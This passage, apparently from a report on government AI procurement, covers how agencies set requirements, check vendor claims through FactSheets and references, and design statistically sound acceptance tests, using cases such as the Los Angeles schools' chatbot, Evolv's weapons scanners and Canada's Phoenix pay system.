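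The numbers are invented, and an agency would have to justify its own. The last sentence will probably make officials uncomfortable because it states how many honest people the agency is willing to inconvenience to catch one cheat. But every threshold implies such a number, and writing it down gives the agency an evaluation factor. Among the offers that meet the minimum, it can award 20 points for each fraud caught and subtract one for each honest claim flagged.

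### Choosing a vendor without technical staff

Department of Veterans Affairs staff lacked the expertise to set good evaluation factors when buying Automated Decision Support, which uses machine learning and software that reads images and text. They told GAO that technical experts need to take part in the award itself for the agency to pick the vendor best able to speed up benefits. GAO does not report which factors the team chose or how the losing vendors would have performed, so it is unclear whether the lack of expertise led to a bad choice.

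A programme manager knows that veterans wait too long and that a wrong denial is worse than a slow approval. To turn this into a scoring rule, the manager has to decide, for instance, how to compare a tool that extracts medical evidence quickly with one that misses fewer documents. A manager who can't do that will tend to score what any official can judge, such as the vendor's experience or schedule, much as CMS did with project plans.

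The same team found the department's standard AI contract language outdated and its standard security language inadequate for protecting veterans' information, so it began writing fuller security terms. Officials said government-wide standard language would help.

### What standard contract language can do

Some standard language now exists. The General Services Administration (GSA) AI clause that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to in draft took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a language model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The wording Will quotes includes no metric or threshold. A vendor whose model is wrong a third of the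 time could therefore comply by showing that it had tried to make the model accurate. To dispute this, the buyer would have to challenge the vendor's engineering practices, which the vendor knows far better.

Other parts of the clause give the buyer more, including the right to run its own automated assessments of the model and to suspend its use at any time. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that materially worsens the model's performance or truthfulness or increases its bias. This goes further than OMB's memo, which only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features. But the reporting duty works properly only if the parties have agreed how to measure performance. The clause covers everything from document tools to chatbots and could hardly contain the right metric for each, so the individual order has to supply it. An agency that treats the standard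 clause as its accuracy requirement can test the model but will have no agreed standard for judging the results.

### Requirements for the people using the system

What happens to claimants depends on how caseworkers handle the fraud tool's alerts. The third tool in the table produces 278 alerts per 10,000 claims, and 198 of them are wrong. If caseworkers clear 80% of the wrong alerts and mistakenly clear 10% of the right ones, about 40 honest claimants remain under suspicion alongside 72 fraudsters. If they are rushed and clear only 10% of the wrong alerts, about 178 honest claimants remain under suspicion, even though the tool meets its requirement equally well in both cases.

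Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that buyers usually leave this side of the system to the vendor's designers. They propose that buyers write requirements on five subjects:

- how well users can understand the system's outputs
- how people can oversee and override it
- what skill and attention it demands of them
- what records it keeps
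- how its behaviour may change over time

For each subject, the buyer starts from an ethical principle, derives a requirement about how people and the system interact, and writes it into a clause. Clauses can set minimum requirements for every offer, factors for comparing offers, or conditions for acceptance. In one example, a case-handling system must let staff override every AI recommendation and must log both the recommendation and the final decision.

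This structure is sensible and covers the steps at which CMS failed. Abbasi and colleagues derived it from existing literature and have not tried it on a real purchase. Their example shows that a requirement can be testable without ensuring effective oversight. A tester can confirm in a minute that the override button works, but Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure or a poor interface can make oversight useless. They suggest acceptance tests in which representative users work through realistic scenarios. A buyer could make this stricter by mixing known wrong alerts into a normal day's caseload and requiring that staff correct, say, 75% of them. But the result would depend on the agency's staffing as well as the vendor's design, so a vendor would have reason to refuse responsibility for it. It would be fairer to make the vendor responsible for the explanations and logs, and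 the agency responsible for the time its caseworkers get.

### Detailed specifications and stated outcomes

A traditional statement of work tells the vendor what to do, often in detail. A performance work statement describes the results the buyer wants and how it will measure them. A statement of objectives gives only the broad aims and leaves vendors to propose the work and the measures. OMB favours these two outcome-based forms for AI, arguing that a statement of work may impose unnecessary limits.

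In January 2012 CMS told CGI to build on a database product called MarkLogic, although few people at either organisation had experience with it and CGI had warned that this could delay the work. Staff on both sides later said that the choice caused problems for the rest of the project. Dictating the method also makes it harder to blame the vendor for the result. But it doesn't always lead to failure: QSSI used the same product for the data hub without the same trouble, apparently because it hired enough people who knew it.

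The case against prescribing the method is stronger for AI, because very few agencies know which model will work best and the answer may change within months. A detailed specification requires the buyer to know, before signing, how the vendor should build the system. Outcome-based buying removes that requirement, but the buyer must know what a good result looks like, how well the current process performs, and how to measure both. The buyer also has more to do after signing, as OMB acknowledges when it tells agencies to expect a more active role in monitoring.

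Agencies may find that part harder. OMB recommends quality assurance surveillance plans, which set out how the buyer will check the vendor's work, partly because the buyer and vendor can negotiate the measures. The HealthCare.gov orders also required these plans. Officials weren't sure whether they had received them, and when staff found a copy in June 2014, nobody knew of it being used. The officials told GAO they had relied on their own judgment and experience to assess quality.

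A request for "flexible, adaptable, and modular" software doesn't include an outcome anyone could measure, though it could also pass for outcome-based buying because it leaves the vendor free to choose the method. An agency short of technical staff may like a statement of objectives merely because it is quick to write. The vendor will then propose the measures as well as the product, and will probably pick measures it expects to do well on.

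For most AI purchases, the buyer should probably specify the outcomes the model must achieve and leave the method to the vendor. It should also specify in detail whatever a performance test won't reveal, including what the system logs, who can see the data, how staff override a recommendation and when the vendor must announce a change. If the buyer ties payment to performance, it has to choose the measure carefully. OMB tells agencies to check that the metrics behind any incentive reflect what they want to achieve. A fraud-detection contract that paid for each alert would reward the vendor for flagging honest people, and where fraud is rare, one that paid for accuracy would reward it for flagging nobody.

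## Checking vendors' claims before a contract is signed

A requirement to catch 80% of fraud does little good if the agency believes every vendor who claims to meet it. At this stage the vendor knows much more about the product than the buyer does and benefits from this information asymmetry. The buyer often can't try the product to close the gap. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use AI systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Until then, a city had to rely mainly on what vendors gave it.

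### Proposals, demonstrations, references and benchmarks

Most formal purchases start with a written proposal. In one IT purchase that Johnson and colleagues describe, a panel of ten city employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications and the project plan. The panel then met to choose about three vendors to invite for a live demonstration, so a vendor with a good product but a poor proposal would have been rejected before demonstrating its software.

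A buyer can learn the price, staffing and proposed terms from a proposal, but not whether the system works. It can hold the vendor to its promises by writing them into the contract.

In a demonstration, the buyer sees that the product exists and what it is like to use, but the vendor normally picks the cases. Even if the buyer picked five at random, a tool that is right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time. With 50 cases, the buyer would expect to see the same tool make about ten mistakes, and the kinds of mistakes would be as useful to know as the number.

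References from existing customers are good evidence about support, outages and unexpected bills. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because the customer may never have measured it, as the Dutch survey showed. Vendors also choose which customers to name, so it is better for buyers to find some customers themselves through published contract notices.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Buyers can use benchmark scores to compare the language models that underlie many products, but a product also includes the vendor's instructions, documents and settings, which the benchmark did not test. Most government tasks have no standard benchmark, so vendors report results on their own private data. Johnson and colleagues found that this made it hard for cities to compare vendors.

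### What vendors wrote on 39 FactSheets

Buyers can also ask every vendor the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, formed by US state and local governments in 2023, publishes an AI FactSheet for this purpose. The sheet has 23 open-ended questions about what the system is for, how the vendor trained it, how well it performs and who oversees it. The coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members, and more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, after a review that mostly checks whether the vendor has filled everything in.

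In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation scored the answers separately, then resolved disagreements by discussion. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, on which 1 meant little or no relevant information and 3 meant specific information. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

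Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 earned the lowest score, 10 earned the middle one, and seven gave specifics. Low-scoring answers included data "collected with proprietary methods" and "tens of thousands of images". Even vendors in the middle group rarely identified whose records they had used, so a city reading about a permit-review tool could not tell whether it was trained on records from similar places.

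The information on performance was no better. Vendors gave no results on 21 of the 39 sheets, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a number but did not describe the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If 85 of every 100 test questions were about office opening hours and the chatbot got all of those right, it would need only 5 of the other 15 to reach 90%, and those 15 might be the questions about eligibility.

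None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. I would not count this heavily against vendors, because there may be no suitable public data for reviewing building permits, and a model may have been trained on any that exists. The buyer's own cases would be a better test.

Vendors gave several reasons for writing so little. Some saw the sheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". That is understandable, since the coalition publishes the sheet in what amounts to a marketplace. Others worried that public records laws would put their answers in competitors' hands. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used.

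These reasons explain the gaps on training data much better than the gaps on performance. A vendor can publish an error rate without revealing how it built the product, and it can test a finished product without knowing what went into the underlying model. A vendor that has never run a proper test, or has run one and disliked the result, would also leave out its error rate. Kuehnert and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusions about vendors' intentions, which can't be determined from the sheets alone.

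Kuehnert and colleagues defend the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation with vendors. One vendor, asked about conditions in which its system performs poorly, wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That answer is useless by itself, but a city could reply with its own use case and ask again. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it, and the vendor and agency kept talking. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the sheets alone, and local governments not to treat them as a rigorous technical evaluation.

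The advice is sensible, though it gives up much of the original aim of providing evidence that a system is safe and fits an agency's needs. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which got them access but may have made them less critical of the sheet. Their sample consists of vendors willing to fill it in, so other vendors probably disclose less in public, though some might disclose more under a confidentiality agreement. The conversation with a vendor helps only if the buyer can recognise a bad answer.

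### Questions that buyers did not ask

Many buyers can't check vendors' claims, judging by the interviews that Johnson and colleagues held with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Sales representatives played a large part in teaching these employees what AI could do, through demonstrations that resembled pitches. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up. Inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor, and vendors tended not to raise such matters unless the city did.

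Before buying software, the cities' IT staff checked its security, ease of use, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. They generally assumed that the program worked as designed, so they never asked how often it would be wrong.

Cities that knew what to ask vendors often couldn't interpret the answers. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy manager, said she asked vendors for their R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model's predictions account for. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she said. A general threshold wouldn't help her much, because an R-squared that is good for one task can be poor for another. Her city could instead measure how well its current method does on the same cases and check whether the tool does better. That takes work, but more of it is work that programme staff understand.

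Several vendors also refused to give accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. Even when a vendor supplies these figures, they can mislead a buyer. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a tool that predicts reoffending. If the tool is wrong about 100 of 1,000 Black defendants and 100 of 1,000 white defendants, it is 90% accurate for both groups. But if its errors label Black defendants high risk and white defendants low risk, the tool discriminates, even though the vendor truthfully reported equal accuracy.

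Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard research lab to look for ways to satisfy the World Economic Forum's AI purchasing guidelines while defeating their purpose. Most of the tricks involved reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor might claim that its model is too complex to explain when a simple model would work equally well. For a tool that sets vaccine priority, it might supply statistics on patients' age and race but not the share with weak immune systems. The lab found few blind spots in the guidelines. Zick and colleagues compare such a list to a pilot's checklist, which is useful only to someone who already knows how to fly.

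Johnson and colleagues found their cities through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. Small cities are probably worse placed to check vendors' claims. Three of the seven cities had already changed their purchasing rules for AI, some by adopting FactSheet questions, so practice may have improved since 2024. But those questions apply mainly to formal solicitations, and cities buy much of their AI in other ways, including purchases too cheap to require a solicitation.

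### The Los Angeles schools' chatbot

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the US, used competitive bidding to award a five-year contract to AllHere, a Boston start-up, according to LA School Report. AllHere was to build a chatbot called Ed that would guide students and families through school. A timeline by Seshadri gives the contract's value as $6.2 million and its start date as July 1, 2023. Education Week (2024) reported that about 1,000 students had piloted Ed since January 2024 and that the district opened it to 55,000 in March.

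By July AllHere had furloughed most of its workers, its founder had left, and the district had switched off the chatbot. Experts told Education Week (2024) that the district seemed not to have defined its problem precisely, and that it had picked an inexperienced vendor and an overambitious timetable. The first problem lay in the district's own requirements, but it could have judged the vendor's experience and the timetable from the proposals.

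Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, said that the chatbot shared students' personal information with outside companies unnecessarily and sent seven of every eight requests through servers overseas. This would have broken the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024). In LA School Report's *Whistleblower*, Whiteley says he warned the district and its inspector general and got no reply. AllHere denied the allegations, according to the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho. The district evidently had the right clause, but to find out where the data goes, somebody has to get a list of the companies and servers involved and check it against the system's logs.

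In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud. *An AI Startup CEO on a Forbes ’30 Under 30′ List* (Newsham, 2024) reports that they accused her of obtaining $10 million from investors by lying about the company's revenue and its contracts with school districts. She has pleaded not guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The charges concern what she told investors, and AllHere may have told Los Angeles something else. Still, a government can check claims like these cheaply and without technical staff by telephoning the districts that a vendor lists as customers. Audited accounts would also help it judge whether the company is likely to last through a five-year contract.

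The case may involve more than poor checking. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, in an investigation that includes the AllHere contract, and he resigned in June. *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reports that he denies wrongdoing and that prosecutors have charged neither him nor Debra Kerr, a sales consultant and longtime associate of his. Kerr says AllHere owes her $630,000 for helping to close the deal. Nobody has established that improper influence decided the award, but if it did, better evaluation would not have changed the outcome.

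The district paid AllHere about $3 million, roughly half the contract's value. Carvalho promised a task force to examine what went wrong, but as of March 2026 the district had announced nothing more about it (Education Week, 2026). In September the district said it had blocked all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*), so it doesn't have to judge each tool individually.

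### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, and it advertised that their AI could tell weapons from harmless belongings. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that these claims were false or unsupported. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing, not whether the scanners worked.

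New York police tried weapons scanners in subway stations in the summer of 2024 and found no guns, some knives and many more false alarms. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, a trial of 3,000 passengers would have about a 74% chance of including nobody with a gun, so it could hardly measure how many guns the scanners miss. To measure that, testers have to carry weapons through the scanners. The trial does measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when guns are so rare. A scanner that caught 95% of guns and wrongly stopped 4% of other passengers would produce about 420 false alarms for every gun it found.

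A vendor may have influenced the published report of an outside test. IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, reported that Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, helped edit the public version of one such report. A buyer shown an outside test should ask who paid for it, who chose the test weapons and whether the vendor could change the text, and should get the full report directly from the tester.

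### Buyers who refused

Some buyers reject a product when the vendor withholds information. Rebecca, an IT director in the study by Johnson and colleagues, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance. The vendor replied that this was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any purchase and considered that answer unacceptable, so she turned the product down. She needed little technical knowledge to see that the vendor had not answered her question. In other cities, reviewers lacked the power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

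The Army needed only arithmetic to decide against the XM-30 targeting software, in a case GAO described. Licensing it for the whole fleet would have cost more than $5 billion over ten years, though the fee may sound tolerable beside the price of an armoured vehicle. The refusal was a success, but it provides little evidence of whether the Army could have caught an exaggerated accuracy claim at a reasonable price.

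### Ten responses became 500

Written claims also now take much less effort to produce. Before a solicitation, agencies often publish a request for information, which asks companies what the market can offer. Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the Department of Transportation, said at a conference in October 2026 that his side used to get perhaps 10 responses to such a request or to a solicitation, and now gets 500 "because everybody puts it in a chatbot" (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). These figures are one official's estimate, not a count. If they are roughly right and each response takes 20 minutes to read, reading time would have grown from half a day to about four working weeks.

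A good proposal used to require staff who understood the work, so its quality was at least weak evidence about the company. When Immigration and Customs Enforcement was looking for a vendor to build software with AI agents, it acknowledged that generative AI makes polished, technically accurate proposals easier to write. It asked the companies how to tell real capability from generated text, though each presumably recommended a method it expected to pass.

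The Defense Department has told bidders that it may use AI to summarise proposals and flag strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that officials will make every final judgment. Michael Brewer, a lawyer quoted by Wilkinson, warns that AI could invent or misdescribe details that matter to the award. Officials would probably catch such a mistake in a proposal they were about to accept, but would be much less likely to catch one in a proposal the AI had ranked 300th.

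An agency could ask bidders for less written description and more output from their systems. It could send every bidder the same few hundred past cases, stripped of personal details and without the answers, and score the answers they return. Scoring 500 files of answers takes little longer than scoring ten. A vendor could have people work through the cases by hand, so the agency would still have to watch the leading systems run on fresh cases before it relied on the scores.

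## Testing a system before accepting it

An agency can score bidders on a few hundred past cases to find out which offer is best, but it needs an acceptance test to find out whether that offer is good enough to use on the public. There is no standard acceptance test. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that this is because AI services are so varied and complex. A face matcher at an airport and a chatbot that explains benefit rules fail in different ways, so each buyer has to build a test around its own cases.

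### The steps of an acceptance test

Suppose the benefits agency has chosen a fraud detector, which must flag at least 80% of fraudulent claims and no more than 2% of honest ones. A sound test would go roughly like this:

1. The agency draws a random sample of recent claims and leaves in the badly scanned and unusual ones.
2. Investigators decide which claims are fraudulent without seeing the tool's output. Two of them judge each claim separately, and a third settles disagreements.
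3. The agency keeps the cases from the vendor. A vendor that hosts the model will see the claims once the test starts, so the agency holds back the answers and never uses the same claims for a later test.
4. Officials write down the pass mark, and what will follow from a fail, before anyone sees a result.
5. Staff run the tool with the scans, equipment and settings that they will use every day.
6. They break the results down by age, nationality and any other group the agency has reason to worry about.
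7. They put the same claims through the agency's existing method.
8. A named official accepts the tool, accepts it for a narrower use, sends it back or ends the contract.

Most of this is organisational work that an agency without data scientists could do. Deciding how many cases to use and interpreting the scores takes some arithmetic.

### How many cases a test needs

A test on a sample only estimates how the tool will do on all claims. If the tool gets a share $p$ of $n$ cases right, the usual 95% margin of error is

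$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a tool scores 95% on 100 cases, its true score could be about 4.3 points higher or lower. On 1,000 cases the margin is 1.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The $n$ in the formula counts only cases of the kind the agency is measuring. For sensitivity, $n$ is the number of fraudulent claims in the sample. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 10 frauds. If a tool caught nine of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

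| Frauds in the sample | Margin if the tool catches 80% | Margin if the tool catches 95% | Random claims to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±4.3 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | ±2.1 points | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±1.4 points | 100,000 |

Few agencies could investigate 40,000 claims for one test. They can save work by investigating every claim the tool flags and only a sample of the others, but finding no failures in the sample doesn't mean there are none. If a system fails at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 1%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%, and after $n$ such trials it could be about $3/n$.

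Suppose the tool flags 239 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find that 90 of those are fraudulent. They then check 1,000 of the 9,761 unflagged claims and find no fraud. Up to 0.3% of the unflagged claims, or about 29, could still be fraudulent. The tool may therefore have caught only 90 of 119 frauds, or 76%, so the agency can't yet say that the tool has met the 80% mark. If the tool actually missed 10 frauds, investigators would probably have to check about 4,000 of the unflagged claims to show that it passed.

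False alarms are much easier to measure overall because honest claims are plentiful, but measuring them for each group is harder. A sample of 1,000 honest claims has only about 100 from a group that makes up 10% of claimants. If the tool wrongly flags five of those, the group's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the agency can't tell whether the tool meets a 3% limit. Measuring a rate near 3% to within one point takes about 1,100 honest claims from each group, so the agency has to draw extra cases from small groups. It should also expect some differences that are due to chance. If it compares 20 separate groups that the tool treats identically, at least one will look significantly different about 64% of the time.

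### Mistakes in the answer key

The formula assumes that the investigators' labels are right. When fraud is rare, even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort the results. Suppose investigators correctly identify all 100 frauds among 10,000 claims but also mislabel 1% of the 9,900 honest claims as fraudulent. Their labels now show 199 frauds, 99 of which are honest claims. A perfect tool would flag only the 100 real frauds, so it would seem to have missed about half.

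The agency would then reject a perfect tool, or accept one that repeats its investigators' mistakes. The second investigator is therefore worth the money, at least for every claim the first one calls fraudulent. Investigators also shouldn't see the tool's score before judging a claim, because some will defer to it and make the tool look better than it is.

### Pass marks, retakes and the existing method

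Officials should set the pass mark before the test, because once they have spent two years on a purchase, 77% will look close enough to 80%. They should also test the winning tool on new cases instead of reusing its score from the selection stage. If five bidders' tools all truly catch 80% of fraud and the agency tries each on 100 frauds, the highest score will average nearly 85% by luck alone.

It is reasonable to let a vendor fix its product and retake the test, but each retake is another chance to pass by luck. A tool with a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The agency should limit the number of attempts and use new cases each time.

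A tool that passes its tests may still not be worth having if the existing method does as well. Running both on the same claims can show whether the tool is better, with fewer cases than one might expect. Suppose the tool catches 83 of 100 frauds and the existing method catches 74. Each figure has a margin of seven to nine points, so the lead could look like luck. But the agency can look only at the claims on which the two disagreed. If the tool alone caught 10 frauds and the existing method alone caught one, equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided only about 1% of the time. VA dropped SoKAT after comparing it with existing solutions, and the General Services Administration reruns a set of tests on the models in USAi, its chatbot platform for agencies, to see whether new versions justify their prices.

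### Why one run is not enough for generative AI

A conventional fraud-scoring model normally gives the same claim the same score, but a language model may answer differently when someone repeats a question or rewords it slightly. Testers who ask each question only once can't detect this variation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's score can fall when it has to be right every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in sets of four close variants. They ran 18 models on the questions repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer every variant in a set correctly on every try. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a set at least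 once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

An agency should not expect exactly these gaps on its own work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. That favours questions that models answer inconsistently, and ordinary questions about benefit rules would probably produce a smaller gap. But errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less there than on text. This matters for agencies that want AI to read scanned forms or photographs.

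Inconsistency limits what the agency can do about a chatbot's errors. Two chatbots could each answer 97% of 1,000 test questions correctly in a single run. If one always gets the same 30 questions wrong, the agency can identify those topics and send them to staff. If the other has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong, the agency has no particular topic to send to staff, and a claimant who asks twice may get two different answers. Running the test ten times would tell them apart, because the first chatbot would be right all ten times on 97% of the questions and the second on only about 74%.

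Repeating a test does not replace adding more questions. Asking 100 questions ten times each shows how consistently the chatbot answers those 100, but the agency still knows very little about the questions it left out. A requirement for a generative system should specify both the number of questions and the number of runs, for example that the system must answer 95% of 1,000 questions correctly on each of ten runs.

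### Phoenix, a payroll system that failed its tests and went live

Canada's Phoenix pay system should have been much easier to test than an AI system, because each paycheque has a correct amount. In 2009 the federal government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, hired IBM in 2011 to adapt a commercial payroll package. The job was still hard, because developers had to program more than 80,000 pay rules and connect the software to 34 personnel systems, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017).

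The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces the system's problems to the spring of 2012, when IBM priced the work at C$274 million but the government had approved only C$155 million. The department did not ask for more money, and the three executives who ran the project worked with IBM to cut the work to fit the budget. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, decided not to test some others, and shortened the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two.

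The department had listed 984 functions that pay staff would need at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were missing when departments started using Phoenix. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's tests and were never retested. About 46 of the 111, or 41%, were therefore missing or had failed. If the auditors chose the 111 at random, which the report doesn't specify, the margin of error is about nine points, and more than 300 of the 984 were probably missing or had failed testing.

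Public Services and Procurement Canada never tested the system as a whole, and it did not complete the final tests by pay advisors, the staff who enter and correct people's pay. Six departments took part in those tests. The four that the auditors spoke to said that results were recorded subjectively and that the criteria for passing were unclear. Some disagreed with Public Services and Procurement Canada about whether a test had succeeded.

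The best chance to find out whether Canada's Phoenix pay system worked was a pilot in one department while the old system went on paying everybody. The executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and because they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. The defects were a good reason to postpone the pilot, but the executives chose to keep the launch date instead.

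Two outside reviews followed. S.i. Systems, hired by the department, concluded in January 2016 that Phoenix was ready, although it had found untested contingency plans and unresolved security risks. The project's executives had approved the review's questions and interviewees, all of whom were project staff. The consultancy Gartner, hired by the Treasury Board Secretariat, which represents the government as employer, reported on February 11 that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time. Gartner advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system alongside Phoenix. The project's executives did not consider the report before the launch. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on February 24 and in the other 67 on April 21.

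By April 2017, about 51% of employees had an error in their paycheque. Two months later, unresolved underpayments and overpayments totalled more than $520 million, and nearly 49,000 people had been waiting more than a year for the government to process a pay request. The department had taken four months to recognise that the problem was serious, even though the people affected were fellow government employees who could check their own pay slips.

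Phoenix cost about $309 million to build, and 2025 estimates put later spending on it at more than ten times that. In 2017 departments expected to spend $540 million on repairs, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that it would take more, noting that the health department in Queensland, Australia, had needed eight years and over $1.2 billion to solve most of a similar problem. CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025) puts spending on Phoenix since 2017 at $3.5 billion or more. In the same month a federal official, Alex Benay, told infotel.ca that taxpayers had probably spent about $5.1 billion on processing the errors.

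### Whether the department lacked skill or ignored what it knew

The department's testers found the defects, and the executives had a summary of the major ones that remained. Just before a briefing in January 2016, 14 departments and agencies, including some of the largest, told the project that they had significant concerns, including about incomplete and unsuccessful testing. So the buyer could find out that the system wasn't ready. But it gave testers vague instructions, and it couldn't explain to auditors how it had calculated some of the measures on its own readiness reports. The auditors also doubted that the executives fully understood how bad the problems were.

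Even so, more skilled testers would probably not have changed the outcome, because their longer list of defects would have gone to the same three executives. Those executives, or people who reported to them, chaired nearly all the project's committees. On February 18, the executives told the Deputy Minister, the department's top official, that everything was ready, without mentioning the defects or Gartner's warning. The department's internal auditors had planned four audits of Phoenix, its files showed, but carried out none. The executives put the schedule and the budget first, which helps explain what the Auditor General's office called an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

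The government had also made it very hard to reject Phoenix. It had expected the system to save $70 million a year, mostly by cutting pay staff, and by early 2016 it had eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions and replaced them with 460 in a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. When other departments raised concerns, the project's representatives answered that there was too little money and too few advisors to keep the old system running. An acceptance test is only useful if the buyer is able to reject a system that fails it. A benefits agency that dismissed its claims investigators before testing a fraud detector would have the same problem.

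Phoenix had more than 100 known defects at the January briefing, and the project's representatives said staff could work around them. Hindsight may make that answer look worse than it was, but Gartner had warned of the central risk in writing before the launch, and the problem it described did occur.

Better software testing alone would not have prevented all of the problems. The queue of pay requests at Miramichi more than doubled in the year before Phoenix arrived, from about 42,000 to 96,000. The plan assumed that each advisor there would handle 200 employees' files, and then 400 with Phoenix, but they were handling about 150. A small pilot would have been enough to test the software and the overworked staff together. About 30% of employees had errors in their pay in early April 2016. At that rate, 20 paycheques checked by hand would include at least one error 99.9% of the time.

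### Running the old and new systems side by side

The same department is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial payroll and personnel system that CP24 describes as AI-powered, under a ten-year contract worth $350.6 million. It has changed its approach to testing. By 2022, three years before the contract, another federal department, Shared Services Canada, was testing whether Dayforce could handle government pay. Early testing can improve the requirements as well as the choice of product. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that this work helped to identify pay rules that the government ought to simplify first, such as those for people who temporarily fill a more senior post.

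Departments will move to Dayforce in waves, as they become ready, starting with three in 2027. Phoenix will keep running until the last one has moved. The government also planned to test the new payroll in parallel, which Gartner had recommended in 2016 but the government had not done. In a parallel run, both systems calculate the same people's pay and staff investigate every difference. Comparing a fraud detector with the existing method on the same claims is the same kind of test.

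The auditors concluded that the government was managing the project in a way that can deliver accurate pay, but this was a judgment about a project still in its planning phase. They also found that the government has not agreed on simpler pay rules with the unions, so it is paying almost $4 million a year for custom additions to Dayforce. The government's estimate of more than $4.2 billion for the whole change also leaves out important costs that departments will bear when they switch.

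Phoenix's errors could also spoil the test of its replacement, Dayforce. If Phoenix has the wrong salary for someone and that record moves to Dayforce, both systems will produce the same wrong paycheque and the comparison will not show the error. If staff correct only one of the records, the paycheques will differ, but staff will still have to work out which system is wrong. In September 2025 the pay centre had a backlog of over 233,000 transactions affecting more than 133,000 employees, and two thirds of them were over a year old. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that by late March 2026 the number of transactions waiting at the centre had fallen by 412,000, or 65%, from its January 2018 peak, which leaves about 222,000. The department has therefore been clearing the backlog first for the departments that will move to Dayforce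 earliest. By September 2025 it had cut its own backlog by close to 45% and that of Shared Services Canada by more than 60%.

In January 2026 the department cut about three years from the schedule, partly to avoid the complexity and cost of running two pay systems for so long. The shorter schedule also gives the department less time to compare the two systems while both are running. The auditors warned that the change could create new risks, which the department would have to identify early to avoid repeating the problems of Phoenix.

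## Purchasing routes and contract terms that limit what buyers can test

The Phoenix executives ignored their testers, but many AI purchases have no testers. Staff can test a product before it goes into use only if they know that a colleague is buying it and the contract gives them access. Johnson and colleagues concluded from interviews in seven US cities that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal solicitation. They did not count purchases, which would be difficult because some of the employees responsible for overseeing AI could not see which tools their colleagues were using.

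### Purchases too cheap to review

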